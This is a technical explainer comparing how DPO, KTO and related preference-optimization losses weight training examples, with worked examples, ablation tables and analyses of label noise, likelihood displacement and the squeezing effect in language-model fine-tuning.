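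$$\rho^+h^+-\rho^-h^-\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{clip}(\rho^+)\,h^+-\text{clip}(\rho^-)\,h^-$$

The superscripts mark the preferred and rejected answers. In the main experiments, the clip keeps each ratio between 0.85 and 1.15. A separate KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

When $\rho^+$ exceeds 1.15 and the clipped margin applies, the formula caps the multiplier at 1.15, but $h^+$ still depends on the policy. The preferred answer therefore keeps a gradient of $1.15\,\beta$ times DPO's sigmoid factor. The paper instead describes the clipping as PPO's mechanism, in which a pair that has moved too far gets no further gradient. One of its propositions gives the capped weight, but the paper calls this weight zero in the proof and the main text.

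Multiplying the implied reward by a ratio also causes a new problem. Both factors contain the policy, so the unclipped term for the preferred answer has the gradient

$$\nabla(\rho^+h^+)=\beta\,\rho^+\,(1+r^+)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

where $r^+$ is the unscaled implied reward in nats. Once $r^+$ falls below −1, the sign flips and the update lowers the preferred answer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues note the extra factor and consider it close to 1 near the reference model. But a 200-token answer reaches −1 nat with an average change of only −0.005 nats per token. Unless an implementation blocks the gradient through the ratio, P²O's curve is not monotonic in the implied reward, so it isn't a value curve in the sense of the HALO definition.

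Their tests used 400 training pairs and 100 evaluation pairs from each of three datasets, and models with up to 1 billion parameters. The measure was the share of evaluation pairs for which the preferred answer had the higher implied reward:

| Model | Helpfulness dialogues, DPO | P²O | Orca, DPO | P²O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58% | 62% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 57% | 65% | 77% | 63% |
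| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 66% | 80% | 73% |

With 100 pairs, the standard error of each figure is about 4 to 5 points, so most of these differences could be chance. The text ranks P²O and a KTO-based variant in the top two throughout, but the Orca results for the two larger models contradict this. The variant's formula presumably contains a sign error, because as printed it would raise the rejected answer's probability.

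On GPT-2, removing the clip from P²O increased the KL divergence from about 0.8 to 61 and cut accuracy from 56% to 48%. In the same paper's stability comparison, plain DPO, which has neither a clip nor a ratio, ended at a KL divergence of only 1.1, so the clip may mostly correct an instability that the ratio introduced. Even with the clip, training collapsed when the number of updates per batch rose from three to five.

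## How does KTO weight good and bad examples?

KTO gives an example the most weight when its implied reward is close to the reference point, and less weight the farther the reward is from that point in either direction. An answer that training has moved far in the wrong direction therefore has as little effect as one the model has learned well. DPO, by contrast, gives its largest weights to badly misordered pairs.

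### From a human value curve to a training loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function in Tversky and Kahneman's curve with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The slope of $z^{0.88}$ is $0.88\,z^{-0.12}$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0, and every example starts at 0 when the policy is a fresh copy of the reference model. The logistic function's slope at 0 is only 0.25. Like the original curve, it is concave for gains and convex for losses.

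Let $z$ be an answer's log-ratio minus the reference point $z_0$. The loss for one example is

$$L=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta z)] & \text{for a good answer}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta z) & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

At $z=0$, an example's loss is half its coefficient $\lambda$. The loss falls towards 0 as the model makes a good answer more likely or a bad one less likely, and it never exceeds $\lambda$. DPO's loss for a pair has no upper limit.

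The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve levels off. The coefficients $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, replace Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion factor.

The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the update weight is

$$w=\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,[1-\sigma(\beta z)]$$

The table compares the sigmoid product with DPO's factor, for which $\beta z$ is the scaled margin of a pair.

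| $\beta z$ | Nats at $\beta=0.1$ | KTO's product | Relative to start | DPO's factor | Relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −50 | 0.0066 | 0.03 | 0.993 | 1.99 |
| −1 | −10 | 0.197 | 0.79 | 0.731 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.197 | 0.79 | 0.269 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0066 | 0.03 | 0.0067 | 0.01 |

KTO's product is DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta z)$ multiplied by $\sigma(\beta z)$. For a good answer the model has learned, the extra factor is close to 1, and the two methods behave alike. At $\beta z=-5$, the extra factor is 0.0067, so DPO's factor is about 150 times KTO's product. KTO thus gives very little weight to an answer labeled good that has become very improbable, whether the label is wrong or the answer is hard to learn.

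KTO also weights the two answers of a pair separately. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$, and training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer by 20 nats and that of the rejected one by 30. DPO gives both answers a factor of 0.269. KTO gives the preferred answer 0.105 and the rejected one 0.045, so the upward push is more than twice the downward one. But the preferred answer's factor was 0.25 before its log-probability fell, so KTO corrects the drop more slowly as the drop grows.

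KTO sets its coefficients by label. A good answer has the coefficient $\lambda_D$ whether its implied reward is above or below the reference point, so KTO's curve has the same slope at a gain as at a loss of the same size. In Tversky and Kahneman's curve, the factor of 2.25 applies only to losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the two schemes match only once training has put every good answer above the reference point and every bad one below it. They suggest trying a larger $\lambda_D$ for good answers below the reference point in future work.

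(The formula for KTO printed by Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, switches at the reference point instead of by label. Taken literally, it would push a good answer below the reference point down even further. Their later analysis uses the correct form.)

A larger $\beta$ narrows the range of implied rewards over which an example keeps much of its weight. The weight drops to a tenth of its starting value at $\beta z=\pm3.64$, or $z=\pm36$ nats at $\beta=0.1$ and $\pm7$ nats at $\beta=0.5$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.1 as a default, smaller values for a model that has already trained on the same data, and values up to 0.5 when the reference model is already very good.

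### Estimating the reference point

Computing KTO's theoretical reference point, the KL divergence, would require sampling answers from the policy, which is slow, so KTO uses the answers already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0:

$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big)$$

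where $y_{m+1}$ means $y_1$. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 5, −1, 3 and 1 nats, the reference point is 2 for every example in the batch. If they have −4, 1, −2 and 1, the average is −1 and the reference point is 0.

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched answers because feedback datasets often contain deliberately good or bad ones, whose implied rewards are unusually large. However, the policy would hardly ever produce a mismatched answer for the prompt it is paired with, so the estimate of the KL divergence is biased, as they acknowledge. They also advise setting $z_0$ to 0 when the reference model has already learned the good answers through SFT, because the estimate then quickly approaches 0.

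The trainer blocks the gradient through $z_0$, so, as Liu and colleagues also note, it affects only where each example sits on the curve. With $\beta=0.1$, raising it from 0 to 20 nats changes the sigmoid product as follows:

| Log-ratio of the answer | $z_0=0$ | $z_0=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| +30 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| −30 | 0.045 | 0.0066 |

So a positive reference point makes good answers saturate later as their implicit reward rises and bad answers saturate sooner as theirs falls, even when the two $\lambda$ coefficients are equal.

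If training raises a good answer's log-ratio in a blunt way that raises the KL divergence just as much, the loss on that example does not fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point therefore also discourages crude changes to the model, but no gradient acts to keep the divergence low. If the log-ratio of a good answer and $z_0$ both rise by 20 nats, $z$ stays the same, and the next update pushes the answer up with the same weight as before.

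### Setting λ for unbalanced data

KTO needs no pairs, so a dataset can contain many more bad answers than good ones, or the reverse. For $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac{3}{2}$$

With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, a trainer would keep $\lambda_U$ at 1 and set $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. If every example starts at the reference point, the total weight on good answers is then 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. This ratio changes during training as the two groups move along KTO's value curve.

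The interval comes from experiments. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on data from three preference datasets, whether good or bad examples were fewer, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that giving good answers extra weight helps because most benchmarks depend more on producing good outputs than on avoiding bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

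They also varied $\lambda_D$ on balanced UltraFeedback data, with $\lambda_U=1$, using the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-β-SFT. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| $\lambda_D$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.0 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 43.0 |
| BBH | 30.5 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

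A value of 1.33 lowers the BBH score by 7 points even though it is inside the recommended interval, compared with a 2-point drop for 0.75, which is outside it. The rule is therefore better as a starting point for tuning than as a fixed setting.

Reweighting can compensate for a large imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed 90% of the good answers from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and still got better results than with DPO on the full data. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) removed 99% of either the good or the bad answers from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogue comparisons. The KTO-trained model's answers won 48% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers when only 1% of the bad answers were left, but 23% when only 1% of the good answers were left.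 In the second case, the model also produced many repeated and meaningless tokens.

Raising $\beta$ tenfold and a hundredfold did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues' own method, PRO, did even worse at first, at 6%, but reached 57% once they strengthened a separate term that keeps the policy near the reference model. KTO has no such term, and a larger $\lambda_D$ only increases the weight on the few remaining good answers.

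### Does the shape of the curve explain the results?

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the parts of KTO by changing them one at a time, again with Zephyr-β-SFT and one pass over UltraFeedback. These results date from 2024:

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Model before feedback training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
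| KTO, concave everywhere ($\log\sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, linear | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The concave version applies DPO's curve to single answers, and its scores are close to DPO's. One possible explanation for KTO's better results is that its curve also flattens for badly wrong examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues take the drops in score as support for their design.

But changing the curve also changes the size of the gradient. At the reference point, the slope with respect to $\beta z$ is 0.25 for the logistic curve and 0.5 for $\log\sigma$, and the linear curve is at least four times as steep as the logistic one. The optimizer, RMSProp, cancels most of a constant difference in gradient size, but not differences that develop during training as examples lose weight under the logistic curve and keep it under the linear one. After the same number of steps, the linear version may have moved too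 far from the reference model. A lower learning rate or a shorter run might have prevented its collapse on BBH.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested all the curves at DPO's default learning rate. They report that performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting, and that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. For models with about 8 billion parameters, they recommend $5\times10^{-6}$ for KTO, compared with a DPO default of $5\times10^{-7}$. Standard KTO would therefore probably have done better at a higher rate. The best rates for the other curves are unknown, and the order in the table could change if each curve were tested at its own best rate.

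The smaller differences may also be noise. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test on 200 problems. If so, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the 4-point loss from removing the reference point could be chance. The 11-point loss from the concave curve is less likely to be chance, but the concave version scored higher than standard KTO on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages (36.6 versus 31.2).

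### Binary classifier optimization

Jung and colleagues developed a close variant of KTO, called binary classifier optimization (BCO), that uses the concave curve with a different reference point. It treats feedback as a classification problem in which the scaled implied reward $\beta r$ should predict whether an answer is good:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta r-\delta) & \text{for a good answer}\\[2pt] -\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r) & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

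BCO weights updates by $\beta\,\sigma(\delta-\beta r)$ for good examples and $\beta\,\sigma(\beta r-\delta)$ for bad ones. These weights shrink toward zero on examples that the model classifies correctly and approach $\beta$ on those it gets badly wrong. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) attributes BCO's stability to these preserved gradients.

The method has a direct link to DPO. For a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, let $s=\beta r_w-\delta$ and $t=\delta-\beta r_l$, so that $s+t$ is DPO's scaled margin. Then

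$$(1+e^{-s})(1+e^{-t})=1+e^{-(s+t)}+e^{-s}+e^{-t}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss for the two answers, and the logarithm of $1+e^{-(s+t)}$ is the DPO loss. The BCO loss is therefore always larger, so making it small also makes the DPO loss small, even though BCO doesn't require paired answers.

The extra terms $e^{-s}+e^{-t}$ are smallest when $\delta$ lies halfway between the two rewards. In practice, Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average reward of good answers and that of bad ones, using a running average. Suppose the scaled rewards are 3 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one:

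| | Combined loss | Factor for the good answer | Factor for the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Classifier, $\delta=0$ | 1.36 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Classifier, $\delta=2$ | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With the reference point at 0, the bad answer gets 15 times the weight of the good one. KTO's logistic curve would give the same two rewards factors of 0.045 and 0.197, a ratio of about 4, so the concave curve is more sensitive to a badly placed reference point. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the classifier without the shift did worse than DPO, and adding the shift roughly closed the gap. The concave curve may thus have scored poorly in the KTO ablation partly because Ethayarajh and colleagues tested it only with the reference point they had designed for KTO.

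However, a drawback of the midpoint is that BCO's weights, like DPO's, do not respond to a fall in probability shared by good and bad answers. If training lowers the log-probability of every good answer by 20 nats and of every bad one by 30, $\delta$ falls too, and the weights depend only on the remaining gap of 10.

BCO also corrects for differences between prompts. Users of a chatbot that writes well but codes badly will mostly approve answers to writing prompts and reject answers to coding prompts, so a model could learn from the topic instead of the quality of the answers. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict, from the prompt alone, whether an example comes from the approved set. They multiply the weight of each bad answer by the predicted odds. A bad answer to a prompt with a 75% chance of coming from the approved set gets three times the weight, and one with a 25%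 chance gets a third.

On simulated user feedback, a 1.6-billion-parameter model won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo after plain classifier training, 13.8% with the shifted reference point, 14.8% with the prompt correction, and 16.2% with both. KTO did not improve the same model on two of the three datasets in this test. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which may have been too low for KTO.

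Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, describe the difference between the two losses at their optimum. When good and bad answers have equal total weight and $\lambda=1$, the sum of KTO's average losses on the two groups is

$$1-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\sigma(\beta z)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\sigma(\beta z)]\big)$$

For a fully flexible model, the largest possible gap between the two averages is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to the same set of answers. BCO's minimum depends instead on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of how far apart the distributions are. KTO's optimum therefore depends only on which label is more common for an answer, while BCO's also depends on how much more common it is.

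### Comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. After SFT, the two methods performed about equally well. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

In a human evaluation, annotators compared outputs from two Mistral 7B models, one trained with KTO and the other with DPO, against the dataset's own answers to 214 prompts. They preferred the KTO model's output to the dataset's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

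These experiments also used DPO's default settings, which may not have been the best for DPO either. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's best learning rate varies with model size and that good settings for one dataset do not carry over to another.

Later studies also differ on KTO's learning rate. *GAW-PO* (2026) trained KTO at $10^{-6}$, half the rate it used for DPO, because higher values made training worse. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used $5\times10^{-8}$ for both methods. The advice to use 2 to 10 times DPO's rate evidently does not apply in every setting.

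Guo and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best results:

| Benchmark | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 18.4% | 17.4% |
| MT-Bench, conversation | 5.52 | 5.98 |
| ARC, school science | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 19.2% | 25.7% |
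| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| GPQA, advanced science | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Each method leads on three benchmarks, so KTO has no general advantage here. On Anthropic-HH, with a Pythia model, KTO clearly beat DPO. Jung and colleagues had found the reverse on the same dataset, where KTO improved only about half as much as DPO, but they used different models and one fixed $\beta$ for all methods. Guo and colleagues also found that KTO could get worse late in training. At $\beta=0.1$, its answers grew from 114 to 236 tokens on average while its win rate fell by 6.6%.

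In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K problems. With five random seeds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 50.5% with KTO and 49.8% with DPO, a difference well within chance. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, so the test could easily have missed a real 2-point advantage for either method. However, KTO's 13.5-point lead on GSM8K from 2024 did not reappear.

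With a 7-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 83.9% and KTO 80.2%. Li used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and the same $\beta$ for both methods, so DPO's lead may reflect those settings as much as its loss function.

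## Which errors does each weighting tend to produce?

DPO and KTO differ most on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. Some of these examples are mislabeled, and others are correct but hard to learn. A value curve gives both kinds the same weight because they have the same implied reward. Raising that weight helps the policy learn the hard examples but also makes it fit the wrong labels, and lowering it does the reverse. Preferred answers also commonly lose probability during training, and answers commonly grow too long. These failures are harder to attribute to the curve, because the data, the overlap between answers and the learning rate can also cause them.

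### Mislabeled and hard examples

Suppose the policy favors the better answer by a scaled margin of $z=3$ on a group of similar pairs, and annotators reversed the label on one pair in ten. DPO weights each correctly labeled pair by 0.047 and each reversed pair by 0.953. In general, a reversed pair gets $e^z$ times the weight of a correct one, or about 20 times here. The reversed tenth therefore has more total weight than the correct nine tenths (0.095 against 0.043), and the margin shrinks until the two balance at $z=\log 9\approx 2.2$. On pairs like these, random labeling errors limit how large a margin DPO learns, but the policy still favors the better answer.

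KTO's factor is the same at $z$ and $-z$, so for similar answers, a "good" label and a "bad" label have the same weight at every implied reward. If annotators mark such answers good nine times out of ten, the majority label always prevails. A mislabeled answer that the rest of the data contradicts also loses weight as the policy moves away from its label.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to KTO's gradient goes to zero as its implied reward goes to plus or minus infinity, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded. They say this may help when feedback is noisy, but KTO may also ignore hard but necessary examples and so underfit complicated preferences.

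The KTO paper suggests a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data as a remedy. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the update weight about sixfold for an answer labeled good that sits 50 nats below the reference point, even though $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. The increase is the same whether the label is right or wrong.

KTO's protection against mislabeled examples also develops only during training. When training starts from the reference model, every example starts at the reference point, where KTO weights examples most heavily, so a mislabeled example seen early has its full effect.

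Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that DPO should work better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO on noisier data. They point to the noise in public datasets to explain why KTO matched or beat DPO in their experiments. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it by varying the amount of noise.

### Training on flipped labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) varied the share of wrong labels in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, but did not test KTO. They randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three seeds.

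| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO (cDPO) | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

cDPO and rDPO both correct for a known rate $\varepsilon$ of flipped labels. cDPO smooths the labels, which subtracts $\varepsilon$ from DPO's factor. rDPO removes the bias that flips cause in the average loss, which adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the factor. Each correction shifts the factor equally for all pairs, including those whose labels the policy contradicts.

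The value curves explain the order of the first three rows. With 30% of labels flipped, a group of similar pairs under DPO settles at a scaled margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. cDPO settles at 0.32 because smoothing pulls the labels further towards a tie. Under rDPO the margin has no finite limit, as with clean labels. Win rates rise with the margin across the three methods, which suggests that much of the damage from random flips comes from learning too little. However, three methods are too few to test this well, and two passes over the data also give a model time to memorize individual wrong labels.

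RW-DPO gives each pair its own reliability $w$ between 0 and 1, and models the probability of the reported label as

$$w\,\sigma(z)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-z)$$

The logarithm of this expression is the pair's value curve, and its slope is

$$\frac{(2w-1)\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)}{w\,\sigma(z)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-z)}$$

At $w=1$, the slope equals DPO's factor. At $w=0.5$, the pair has no effect, and below 0.5 the update favors the answer the annotator rejected. When $w$ is strictly between 0.5 and 1, the curve flattens for badly misordered pairs, as KTO's does. For example, at $w=0.9$ and $z=-5$, the slope is 0.05, compared with 0.99 for DPO.

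The method starts from a DPO-trained policy and alternates between updating the reliabilities $w$ and the policy. A penalty on $-\log w$ keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for every pair whose label matches the policy's ranking or contradicts it only mildly. The method divides the margins by a robust estimate of their standard deviation before computing $w$, so the threshold doesn't depend on $\beta$ or the stage of training. With the language-model settings, a pair whose label contradicts the policy's ranking by two standard deviations gets a reliability of 0.66 on the first pass. If its unscaled $z$ is also −2, its factor drops from 0.88 to 0.09.

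RW-DPO's reliabilities identify the flipped labels only roughly. In the language-model experiment, it reduced the reliability of 30–31% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the correct ones, so at most half of the pairs it flagged had a wrong label. In a simulation where only clear-cut comparisons were flipped, it flagged 95% of the flipped pairs and 0.8% of the rest.

Part of this difficulty would remain for any method. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped, even someone who knows the true margin $d$ must misjudge which it is with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a true margin of 2, this minimum is about 12%. A close comparison whose label disagrees with the policy could be an error or an ordinary narrow preference, and one label isn't enough to tell which.

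Finding the flipped labels may not be what raised the win rates. PLC-DPO mixes the loss for each pair with the loss for its reversed label, according to the pair's margin. Its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues had flipped no labels. UltraFeedback may already contain enough labeling errors to explain that, or reducing the pressure from contradicted pairs may help even when their labels are right. The second explanation would be a reason to prefer a curve that saturates on both sides, like KTO's.

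### How a preferred answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so the loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less probable. Suppose a model must reply No, Never or Yes to a question, and the data prefer No to Never. A language model computes each token's score from a vector for that token and a hidden state that encodes the text so far. For simplicity, each vector here is a single number for how negative the word is: 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes. The score is this number times the hidden state $h$, plus a constant.

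The score of No minus that of Never is then $-h$ plus a constant, so DPO lowers $h$. Lowering it by 1 changes the scores by −1, −2 and +1:

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Probability after | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.575 |

The margin has grown by 1 nat, and with $\beta=1$ the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. But the preferred answer, No, has lost almost half its probability, and the model now usually answers Yes. If training could adjust the three scores independently, a DPO step would raise the score for No, lower the score for Never and leave Yes alone, so No would always gain probability. In this example, No loses probability because the tokens share the hidden state.

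Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it in real models under similarly simple conditions. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one token indicating whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, for ten prompts, and averaged the largest drop in the preferred token's probability from each run.

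| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens of a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the rows with a dash, probability went to harmless variants of the preferred token, such as a lowercase "yes". When the preferred and rejected tokens were similar, probability went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning.

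Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO, whose curve has a finite target and a very different shape from DPO's, so the logistic shape is not the cause. Both losses depend only on a gap between two log-probabilities.

They leave KTO to future work, but we can partly tell from its formula whether it causes displacement too. When training starts from the reference model, KTO gives both answers in a pair the same factor, 0.25, so its first update on the pair has the same direction as DPO's and half the size. Any displacement that begins with DPO's first step must therefore begin under KTO as well.

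DPO and KTO then behave differently, because KTO weights each answer by its own implied reward. After the change in the No/Never example, with $\beta=1$ and a reference point of 0, KTO's push on the hidden state has dropped to 13% of its starting strength, and DPO's to 54%. KTO would therefore nearly stop the displacement. With $\beta=0.1$, KTO's push would still be almost at full strength, so the preferred answer's probability could fall much further before the displacement nearly stopped.

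Preferred answers can also lose probability under KTO in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that too high a learning rate makes the implied rewards of both good and bad answers fall, when ideally those of good answers would rise or stay level.

An earlier explanation, which *MaPPO* (2025) attributes to later work by Rafailov and others, suggests that the decline is inevitable. If preferred answers are distributed like the reference model's own outputs, as they may be after SFT on those answers, their average implied reward equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Any change to the policy then lowers their average log-probability, whichever loss function is used.

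This explains some of the decline, but the condition doesn't always hold. Razin and colleagues observed displacement in base models without SFT. In their other experiments, preferred answers gained probability when the two answers in each pair differed enough.

### Similar pairs and lost refusals

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $S^-$ the sum for the rejected one. Then

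$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall. If $S^+=(3,0)$ and $S^-=(6,0)$, the score is $18-9=9$. If $S^-$ is $(0,6)$ instead, the score is $0-9=-9$. Pairs with a longer rejected answer tend to score high because the hidden states of different answers usually point in similar directions, as in the first case, so extra tokens in the rejected answer increase the first term.

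To test the score, they trained three models with DPO on sets of 512 pairs from five points of the score's range. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the fall. DPO's weighting can't explain these differences, because every pair starts with the same weight.

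In the most serious case, Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench dataset. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model and marked a refusal as preferred over a harmful answer. If both answers were refusals or both were harmful, a reward model chose between them. DPO made the models refuse less often, by similar amounts on training and test prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

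For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on these pairs is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Penalizing one refusal also lowers the probability of the other, and harmful answers become more likely. Razin and colleagues found a similar drop when they trained separately on pairs of two harmful answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the refusal rate from dropping, but improved it less. Training with the same DPO loss on a separate set of human-labeled answers caused no displacement. In this experiment, the choice of pairs mattered more than the weighting curve.

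### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the probabilities of many responses during DPO, including rephrased versions of the preferred and rejected answers, and found that none rose. The preferred answer rarely loses probability during SFT, so they looked for the cause in DPO's penalty.

Consider a penalty on a single token. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of token $k$ changes the score of token $i$ by

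$$\Delta s_i=\eta\,(\pi_i-\mathbf{1}[i=k])$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ is 1 for the penalized token and 0 for the rest. Every other token's score therefore rises in proportion to the probability the token already has. With $\eta=1$ and four tokens, the effect depends strongly on which one the trainer penalizes:

| Token | Before | After penalizing D | After penalizing A |
|---|---|---|---|
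| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Penalizing D, which had only 1% of the probability, moves ten percentage points to A, mostly from B and C. Penalizing A spreads the probability it loses over the alternatives. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove that it occurs in logistic regression and show that it is stronger when the penalized token is less likely and when the distribution has a sharper peak. The effect of a sharper peak fits their finding that the probability of preferred answers falls further under DPO if the model has had more SFT beforehand.

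At a single position with independent scores, DPO's reward for the preferred token would outweigh this squeezing effect. But once two answers differ, their later tokens follow different text, so DPO penalizes the rejected answer's tokens at positions where no reward offsets the penalty. The squeezing there can also affect the preferred answer through shared parameters. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the probability went to the greedy continuation, the text a model produces by taking the most likely token at each step. They suggest that this is why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

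Ren and Sutherland's theory predicts that the source of the rejected answers matters, because penalizing unlikely tokens does the most harm. Answers written by people or other models often contain tokens that are unlikely under the policy, while answers sampled from the policy itself contain mostly likely ones. However, the refusal experiment used the models' own samples and still caused severe displacement, so sampling from the policy doesn't prevent displacement when the answers in a pair are too similar.

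The value curve affects squeezing somewhat, through saturation. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, finds that this is often not enough when the rejected answer is already easy to tell apart. At the start of training, neither DPO nor KTO reduces the weight of a rejected answer because the answer is very unlikely. PPO-Clip stops penalizing a token once its probability has fallen by 20% within a round of sampling, so D's own penalty would stop for that round once its probability fell to 0.008.

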